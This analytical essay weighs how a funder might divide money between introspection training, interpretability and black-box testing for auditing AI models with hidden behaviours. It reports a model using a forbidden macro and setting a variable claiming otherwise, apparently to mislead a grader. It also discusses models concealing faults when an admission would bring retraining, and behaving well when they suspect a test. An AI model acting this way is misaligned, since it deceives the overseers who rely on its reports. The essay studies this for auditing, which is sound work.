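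Sheshadri and colleagues scanned the transcripts of their audits and found that in 20.3% of them the target model had finished its reply and then written an invented user message. Nearly all of these transcripts came from models with the stricter training against confession. The likely cause is a mistake in AuditBench's training data, in which an average of 11.2% of the training pairs for those models used a user's message as the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all their experiments. On prompts chosen to test for the problem, the worst model's rate of invented messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%.

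The adapter paper's 53% fits the older results better. Before the correction, chat alone scored about 37% and the best tools scored above 50%. If Shenoy and colleagues used the old models, the adapter's 59% was also measured on them, and its score on the corrected models is unknown. The mistake may have hurt the black-box tools more than the adapter, because some of the best black-box tools have the target write user messages, which the faulty data had distorted. Nobody has tested this explanation.

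A one-point lead would also be too small to separate from chance. If all 896 runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between two rates near 59% would be

√(2 × 0.59 × 0.41 / 896) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. Six points would then be a fairly clear lead. The runs cover only 14 behaviours, however, so a ranking on new behaviours is less certain than this formula implies. On present evidence, the adapter is about as good as the best black-box tool. It is probably better than the white-box tools, where its lead was 15 points, though that comparison seems to predate the correction as well.

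These differences matter less for a release decision than for ranking the methods. Suppose again that an auditor puts the chance of a serious fault at 10% and that follow-up tests rule out wrong guesses. If the success rates held for natural faults, an audit that found nothing would lower that chance to 6.7% with chat alone, 4.5% with the best black-box tool and 4.4% with the adapter.

### Testing whether the tools complement each other

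All these scores come from adding one tool at a time to chat. They show which tool to choose if an auditor can have only one, but they cannot show whether self-report and interpretability complement each other. For that, an experiment needs four success rates: p₀ with chat alone, p_S with a self-report tool added, p_W with a white-box tool added, and p_SW with both. For this audit, the tools are complements if

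p_SW − p_W > p_S − p₀

Self-report must raise the success rate more when the auditor has the white-box tool than when they don't. This is the discrete version of a positive ∂²V/∂s∂m, with the success rate standing in for V.

The older figures can illustrate the test. If p₀ is 37%, p_S is 59% and p_W is 44%, the dividing line for p_SW is 59 + 44 − 37 = 66%. Suppose the two tools find the behaviours that chat misses independently of each other. The expected rate is then

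p_SW = 1 − (1 − p_S)(1 − p_W) / (1 − p₀) = 1 − (0.41 × 0.56) / 0.63 ≈ 64%

This is just below the line, because the two tools would find some of the same behaviours. Independent tools are therefore weak substitutes, even though an auditor would do better with both than with either. To get above 66%, the tools would have to help each other, for example if the adapter suggested several behaviours and the activations showed which one was real. A result of 59% would mean that the white-box tool added nothing to the adapter. The result could be lower still, given how easily extra tools distracted the investigator.

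No published audit appears to report all four rates for both a self-report tool and a white-box tool. AuditBench never combined two added tools, and Shenoy and colleagues always added a single tool to chat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave an agent chat, data analysis and interpretability tools together. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly suggest using natural language autoencoders to generate hypotheses, then checking them with more resource-intensive methods. These examples show that tools can work in sequence, but not how often the agent would have succeeded without one of them.

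The results for single tools give some indirect evidence about combining them. Activation oracles and the tool that writes user messages both exposed the model that disliked AI regulation, so using both would have added little there. Only the user messages exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. This comparison could be extended to all 56 models, since Sheshadri and colleagues published each tool's success on each model. But it would overstate the benefit of having both tools, because the investigator with Petri transcripts could still chat but missed behaviours that it would have found by chatting.

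The missing experiment would take little work compared with building the tools. Both groups released their models, and Sheshadri and colleagues also released their agent. Running all four configurations on the corrected models would take 3,584 audits and about 90 million tokens from the investigator, plus the compute for the 70-billion-parameter targets. A stronger investigator should repeat the test, because a real gain from combining tools might not show up with a weak one.

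Even then, the result would describe only the current tools, whereas a funder needs to know what additional money would achieve. A more informative experiment would compare an earlier and a later adapter, each with and without the white-box tool. If upgrading the adapter helped investigators more when they also had the white-box tool, that would be evidence that the two are complements at the margin.

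### What each method costs

Published audits report what each method requires more often than its price or staff hours. The table compares the requirements.

| Method | Work before the first audit | Reuse | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat alone | None | Any model | A chat window |
| Black-box tools with generated prompts | Designing and testing the prompts | Any model that allows such prompting | Control over the prompt format |
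| Steering | A few contrasting prompts and a choice of strength | New vector for each model | Activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Training and labelling, unless someone has done it | Fine-tuned copies of the same model | Activations |
| Introspection adapter | 598 fine-tuned models and two stages of adapter training | Fine-tuned copies of the same model | Weights |
| Natural language autoencoder | Training two altered copies of the target | Mainly the model it came from | Weights and activations |

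Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter takes a lot of resources to develop but few to apply. They trained their main adapter on the 598 models in six categories, though fewer might be enough. A simpler adapter trained on all eight categories but only 40% of the behaviours kept its full performance on AuditBench. With Qwen3 14B, cutting the training samples from 100 to 12 lowered the rate of correct reports by only 6%.

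It is harder to save work when choosing the mix of training models. Adding models with harmless roles lowered the average rate of correct reports on one set of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapter not to predict harmful behaviour. They can't yet tell in advance which mix will suit a given audit, so a team will probably need to train several adapters to get a good one.

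Developing an adapter is easiest to justify for a company that lets customers fine-tune its model and has to screen many copies. Shenoy and colleagues imitated an attack on such a service with nine models fine-tuned to answer encoded harmful requests. Another model summarised the adapter's reports into five guesses, which included the hidden behaviour 57.8% of the time. But an adapter works only on copies of the model it was trained on, so a developer that replaces its base model has to repeat most of the development work.

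White-box tools need less preparation if somebody else has already built them. For AuditBench, the researchers used autoencoders that Goodfire had released for Llama 3.3 70B. They still had to filter the output for an agent to use, discarding features about grammar and positions where the features did not fit together. Full audits were too expensive to repeat for every change, so they tuned the filters on cheaper tests. An auditor of a new or closed model would first need the developer to supply an autoencoder or give enough access to train one. Natural language autoencoders remove the need to label features but take a lot of compute to train.

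Black-box tools work without activations or weights, but they need more than an ordinary chat window, because the auditor has to write part of the model's reply or make the model write as the user. A developer could allow this without handing over the model. On AuditBench, the best black-box tool scored 58.0% and the adapter 59%, so an outside auditor with that access would do nearly as well without the adapter.

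That result may not hold for faults that leave no revealing text in the training data. The favouritism was found because the target had been trained on conversations with people from Anthropic and could write more of them. A habit that a model picked up during reinforcement learning might leave nothing comparable to write out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a possible case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview before its release. The model used a macro in a task that forbade macros, and it set a variable stating that it had used none. The autoencoder's explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. An auditor could have found the forbidden macro by reading the code, but not the apparent motive. The case gives no success rate to compare with AuditBench's, because nobody knows how many similar cases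 the method missed.

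## How to split a budget under each outcome

### Who pays now

No large funder of AI safety research gives a separate figure for introspection in its current calls or grant announcements. The published totals cover safety research as a whole, a single organisation, or interpretability defined broadly enough to include some work on self-report.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has lately favoured large grants to whole organisations. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of AI safety organisations, offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, according to *Open Thread 451* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. *Open Thread 445* on the same blog mentions $160 million for Resolution, a new group that combines automated alignment research with theory. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes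 a $36 million grant to Redwood Research. None of these grants is specifically for introspection or interpretability. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* put planned spending on technical safety at roughly $40 million over five months. An older Open Philanthropy list of $15.7 million in grants groups recipients by research direction, including interpretability, so a funder could publish this sort of breakdown.

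Schmidt Sciences comes closest to naming both fields. Its 2026 interpretability pilot offered $300,000 to $1 million per project, over one to three years, for work on detecting and reducing deception by language models. Schmidt Sciences wants tools that beat baselines that don't use the model's weights, such as black-box testing. It also considers training models to report their intentions, goals and preferences a promising way to make them easier to monitor, so this interpretability budget could fund introspection training. General-purpose auditing methods qualify only if applicants assess how they contribute to the study of deception. A second Schmidt Sciences call, on the science of trustworthy AI, offered grants of up to $5 million. Both calls closed in May 2026.

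The UK AI Security Institute awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the first round of *The Alignment Project*, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Applicants outnumbered grants by more than 13 to 1. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the Institute's announcement, does not break the funding down by research area. The Institute promised another round for the summer of 2026, but now says on the project's home page that a similar programme is unlikely this year. Its *Grants* page also describes a smaller Challenge Fund, with £50,000 to £200,000 per project.

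Companies and investors pay for a good deal of interpretability. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic (Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), then $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*). The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI considered buying the company after its own AI caused security breaches in the summer of 2026.

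Spending inside the laboratories is harder to determine. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic's interpretability team separately from the "model psychiatry" team that Lindsey leads, but the list doesn't show their budgets. Outside the laboratories, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which is enough for a lot of introspection training on small models.

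Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed at $1.5 trillion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, though many of its staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Only a small part of the new money is likely to reach AI safety, but that could still change how much each field receives within a year or two.

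### An invented budget of ten units

An invented example shows what is at stake in the choice. Suppose a funder divides 10 units, say $10 million, between introspection (x) and interpretability (y), so that x + y = 10. Introspection research makes self-report able to find a given fault with probability p, and interpretability research gives its tools a probability q:

p = 1 − e^(−2x/5)

q = 1 − e^(−y/5)

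Introspection and interpretability research both have diminishing returns, because each further unit removes a fixed share of the remaining failures. Introspection is more productive, since its first unit raises p from 0 to 0.33, while the first unit of interpretability raises q from 0 to 0.18.

If either method can find a fault alone, and each misses faults independently of the other, the chance of finding the fault is

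1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − e^(−(10 + x)/5)

This keeps rising with x, the amount spent on introspection, so the funder should spend the whole budget on introspection. If a report counts only when interpretability confirms it, the chance is pq, which is zero when either field gets the whole budget and highest when x is about 4.2.

| Spent on introspection | Either method works alone | Report must be confirmed | Average at even odds |
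|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 4.2 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

A funder who chooses the 4.2 split loses 0.04 if either method would have worked alone, while one who spends everything on introspection loses 0.56, the whole value of the programme, if reports need confirming. A funder who is unsure should therefore stay close to the 4.2 split. Even someone 90% sure that either method works alone should keep about 3.7 units for interpretability, and should drop it entirely only if more than 98% sure.

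At even odds, the best hedge is x of about 4.5, with an expected value of 0.75. A funder who knew the answer in advance would choose 10 or 4.2, depending on the answer, and expect 0.77, only about 0.02 more. The hedging funder could therefore spend about 0.6 of the 10 units, or $600,000 out of $10 million, to learn the answer and be no worse off. The missing four-way experiment on AuditBench would almost certainly cost much less, but it would answer only part of the question.

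Knowing the answer is worth about 0.28 to a funder who would otherwise have put everything into introspection. So research that settles the question is most valuable to people who already feel sure of the answer, and these people are also the least likely to fund it.

Progress in introspection can also move money toward interpretability. Suppose introspection were only as productive as interpretability, with p = 1 − e^(−x/5). The best split in the confirmed case would be 5 and 5, with a value of 0.40. Doubling introspection's productivity raises the value to 0.56 but lowers introspection's share from 5 to 4.2, because reports become plentiful sooner and the shortage is then in confirming them. In the other case, every split is worth 0.86 when the two are equally productive, but once introspection is more productive, the funder should spend nothing on interpretability. A striking new result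 on self-report therefore doesn't justify cutting interpretability until the funder has some view on whether reports need confirming.

### Which assumptions drive the result

Knowing the answer is worth little in this example mostly because the budget is large. With 10 units, interpretability alone would find 86% of faults if it could work unaided, so a wrong split does little harm in that case. With only 2 units, the best hedge at even odds puts about 1.8 into introspection. Knowing the answer is then worth 0.03 on an expected value of 0.28, about a tenth instead of a fortieth. At this budget, introspection's productivity also has almost no effect on the split, because neither method has reached steeply diminishing returns.

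Whether the two methods find faults independently matters nearly as much. If they tend to find the same faults, so that using both is no better than using the stronger one, the 4.2 split would find 81% of faults, against 98% for introspection alone. Hedging would then lose 17 percentage points instead of 4. Some overlap is likely, because on AuditBench different tools sometimes exposed the same model.

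The confirmed case is strict because it gives no credit for an unconfirmed report or for a fault that interpretability finds without a report. Real auditors can follow up a lead by testing the model's behaviour, and white-box tools sometimes find faults without a report. Partial credit for either would reduce the 0.56 loss, but the loss would still be much larger than 0.04 unless the credit were large.

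The example includes no penalty for false alarms. If it did, introspection would look worse wherever reports are fluent but often wrong, as many reports from Shenoy's adapter were in independent tests. The constants in p and q are also invented. Nobody has measured how fast either field improves per dollar, and the published audits compare tools at one moment without measuring the effect of more money.

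### When others already pay for one side

The example assumes that a single funder controls all the money, which is never true. Suppose other funders have already put 8 units into interpretability and none into introspection, and a new funder has the remaining 2. The new funder should put both units into introspection, whether introspection can replace interpretability or depends on it. That gives 0.91 if either method works alone and 0.44 if reports need confirming, whereas adding the 2 units to interpretability would give 0.86 and zero.

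Staffing and funding probably favour interpretability. In 2025, far fewer people worked on training models to introspect than on reverse-engineering them or building sparse autoencoders, and no introspection company has raised money on the scale of Goodfire, an interpretability company. So it seems a philanthropic funder should favour introspection.

But y should include only interpretability that can confirm a report. Investors in a start-up want products, and Goodfire describes its aim as understanding and editing models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces a change of direction by Google DeepMind's team that may produce better detectors but fewer accounts of how a model reached an answer. In the confirmed case, if none of the other funders' 8 units goes to methods that can check a self-report, the new funder should split its 2 units almost equally. If 2 of the 8 do, it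 should put nearly all of its money into introspection. What existing interpretability grants could confirm therefore matters much more to a funder than their total size.

Companies may also stop sharing the interpretability tools they fund. Had OpenAI bought Goodfire, whose autoencoders AuditBench relied on, it might have kept later tools to itself. Funding could also fall. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading laboratories lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. If that happened, employees of AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation and probably several large donors would all have less to give at once. A funder who leaves interpretability to the companies is assuming that this won't happen, or that safety research will matter less if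 it does. Chen's commenters reasonably raise the second possibility, but models already in use would still need auditing.

### Black-box testing as a third use

Some of the money could go to black-box testing instead of either field. It doesn't need access to the model's internals or the model's cooperation, and on AuditBench the best black-box tools did about as well as the introspection adapter. Even a little spending on it is useful, while two methods that only work together achieve very little until both are reasonably good. But black-box testing can't find every fault, because some don't show up in any behaviour a tester would think to check.

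To compare them, suppose z units of testing find a fault with probability 0.6 × (1 − e^(−z/5)). The ceiling of 0.6 is roughly the success rate of AuditBench's best black-box tool. The other column shows the confirmed case from above, with the best split of the money.

| Total budget | All on black-box testing | Introspection plus confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
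| 10 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

If models' introspective reports need confirming, a small funder should pay for testing and leave it to a larger funder to support both introspection and interpretability research, or join a consortium that can afford both. The Alignment Project is one such consortium, but its members include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the research would examine.

Testing also helps the other two. It provides ground truth for self-reports about behaviour and a baseline that a white-box tool must beat to justify its extra cost. Schmidt Sciences includes that standard in its interpretability call and also welcomes negative results in which black-box fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability. More funders could do the same. On AuditBench, though, the best white-box tool did much worse than the best black-box one, so applying the standard strictly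 today would exclude most of what interpretability researchers could submit. That seems too strict for tools meant to catch faults that black-box testing cannot find, so funders could include such faults in the test.

### Researchers' time and access to models

Funding can grow faster than the supply of trained researchers. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving says that 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Learning to trace circuits or validate a deception detector takes years, and a researcher who leaves for a product team may not come back. Introspection training uses fine-tuning, which many machine-learning engineers already know, so a funder could expand it more quickly.

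Neglecting interpretability for a few years is harder to repair than neglecting introspection, which is a reason to keep a minimum in interpretability even while evidence favours self-report. Suppose a funder spends nothing on interpretability for several years, then learns that reports need confirming after all. If the few remaining interpretability researchers can use only 2 of its 10 units and the other 8 go to introspection, the value is 0.32 instead of 0.56.

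The same reasoning applies to small black-box and introspection groups, but cash flow is the more likely problem for them. The UK Institute's Challenge Fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. A new three-person team may not be able to wait for the money as a university can.

Access is a second limit, because an outside group with plenty of compute may still have no activations from a closed model. Schmidt Sciences offers computing resources and credits with frontier model providers, and Thinking Machines' grants are for open-weight models, but neither gives researchers access to the internals of the newest commercial systems. If a grant depends on activations from a closed model, the funder should ask for the developer's written agreement before paying. Developers will sometimes bring outsiders in, at least after something has gone wrong, as OpenAI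 did when it invited Redwood after the Hugging Face breach. Without an agreement, the money does more good on open models, or on black-box work that needs only a somewhat more flexible chat interface.

### Splits for four outcomes

The table splits the next $10 million from a philanthropic or public funder, assuming that laboratories and investors keep funding interpretability roughly as they do now. The figures are judgements based on the reasoning above, and another funder could reasonably change any of them by about $1 million. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders count as interpretability here because they read one model's activations from outside.

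| If self-reports turn out to be | Introspection | Interpretability | Black-box testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, and checkable from behaviour | $5m | $1m | $4m |
| Reliable only where activations confirm them | $3.5m | $4.5m | $2m |
| Sensitive only to generic anomalies | $1m | $5m | $4m |
| Reliable until the model has reason to conceal | $1.5m | $5.5m | $3m |

#### Reliable and checkable from behaviour

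Li's view points to this outcome, and following the example would put the whole budget into introspection. A large share should still go to behavioural testing, because if behaviour confirms reports, the lesson about complements applies to introspection and testing instead.

Within the $5 million, the funder should pay first for reports on faults that nobody implanted, because good results on implanted faults already exist and developers have their own reasons to improve on them. A company that screens its customers' fine-tuned copies would probably pay for an introspection adapter itself, but it has less reason to pay for an independent study of what the adapter misses. The $4 million for testing should cover those studies, along with new black-box methods that could make self-report unnecessary for some faults.

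The $1 million for interpretability funds a few groups working on detectors that developers never train against. This outcome rests on evidence from present models, and a single new training method could change it. The money also pays for simple tools such as concept vectors, which introspection researchers will keep using whatever happens to the rest of the field. Outside researchers would do comparatively well under this outcome, because a developer could train the adapter and let an auditor question the model through it without sharing the weights.

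#### Reliable only where activations confirm them

Under this outcome each field needs the other, and the 4.2 and 5.8 split would be about right for the total funding from all sources. The table gives introspection nearly half of what the two fields receive because other funders already pay for interpretability. It gives interpretability the rest because so little of that existing money pays for confirmation.

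The $4.5 million should go to tools that could check a model's reports about itself in deployment. Part of it would pay for linear probes and the labelled lies needed to test them. A few long grants to groups that trace circuits seem better than many short ones for checking claims about how the model reached an answer. A new sparse autoencoder with better reconstruction would qualify only if its makers showed that it catches false reports.

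It would make sense to award some grants in pairs, with one team improving a model's reports about itself and a second, separately funded team trying to refute them on the same model. The two teams should use different instruments. This would give a funder the four-way comparison that the published audits lack, and would show within a year or so whether more money for one side raises the value of the other.

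Access matters more here than under any other outcome. If the developer of a closed model refuses to share activations, q is zero for outsiders on that model, and so is the value of their introspection research on it. The funder could support research on open models only, which at least produces methods that developers can adopt, or spend part of the money on negotiating access. Testing gets its smallest share in the table because, under this outcome, behaviour settles little about the reports that matter.

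#### Sensitive only to generic anomalies

In this outcome, a model can tell that something unusual is going on inside it, as many models in the injection experiments could, but its account of what happened is mostly guesswork. Its reports would then help people choose which conversations to inspect. How useful that is depends on how many conversations someone would otherwise have to inspect.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations contain an internal disturbance that matters. Suppose also that the model notices these disturbances as well as Gemma noticed injected concepts after researchers removed its refusal direction, with 63.8% detection and 7.3% false alarms. It would flag about 6 of the 10, along with about 72 ordinary conversations. An interpretability team would then inspect about 80 conversations instead of 1,000, but would miss about 4 of the disturbances. This would save a lot of work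 if inspection means running a natural language autoencoder or tracing a circuit, but none if a probe can scan all 1,000 anyway. Natural disturbances may also be fainter than injected ones, in which case the model would detect fewer of them.

Most of the money should therefore go to reading the content of activations, because the model's report no longer supplies it. Even the alarm might work better if it read the middle layers instead of the model's answer. A million dollars for introspection is enough to test whether the alarm detects disturbances that nobody injected, and whether ordinary training weakens it between releases. The $4 million for testing covers faults that show up in behaviour without any unusual internal state, because a habit that training has made normal may not register as an anomaly.

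#### Reliable until the model has reason to conceal

This outcome is the hardest to recognise, because a model that reports accurately in every test and hides only what would disadvantage it would look just like the first outcome. A funder could move money out of interpretability on strong evidence and still be wrong about the cases that matter most.

The example can be adapted to it. Let u be the share of harm that comes from faults the model has no reason to hide, such as a bad habit picked up from mislabelled data. For those faults either method works alone, and for the rest only interpretability does:

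V = u[1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)] + (1 − u)q

With the same p, q and total budget, the best amount for introspection is

x = 2.5 × ln(u / (1 − u))

or zero if u is one half or less. If 90% of the harm comes from faults that the model would report, introspection should get 5.5 of the 10 units. At 80% it gets 3.5, and at 50% nothing. Because u counts harm and not faults, rare concealment can still dominate. If one fault in ten is concealed but does ten times the damage of the others, u falls to 0.47 and the best amount for introspection is zero.

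The table still allots $1.5 million to introspection research, mostly to find out when models' reports become unreliable. Researchers could give models a reason to hide something, for example by telling them that an admission will lead to retraining, and measure how much accuracy falls compared with asking the same question when an admission has no consequences. Under this outcome, introspection training without such tests could do more harm than good, since it would raise confidence in reports that fail exactly when a model has something to hide.

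The case for spending $5.5 million on interpretability rests on the assumption that models have less control over their activations than over their words. Lindsey's experiments suggest that models do have partial control over their activations, so the money should favour several detectors that work differently, including at least one that no developer has trained against. The people who hold that detector should preferably not depend on the developer for their salaries. This need for independence is the strongest argument for public and philanthropic money in a field where companies already spend heavily, and a reason to be careful with consortium funding from those companies.

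Black-box testing drops to $3 million because a model that conceals things from a questioner may also behave well when it suspects a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did before its release. Testing is still worth that much if the money goes to settings the model cannot easily tell from real use and to records of what it did in deployment. Developers own those records, so here too the grant is worth little unless they agree to share them.
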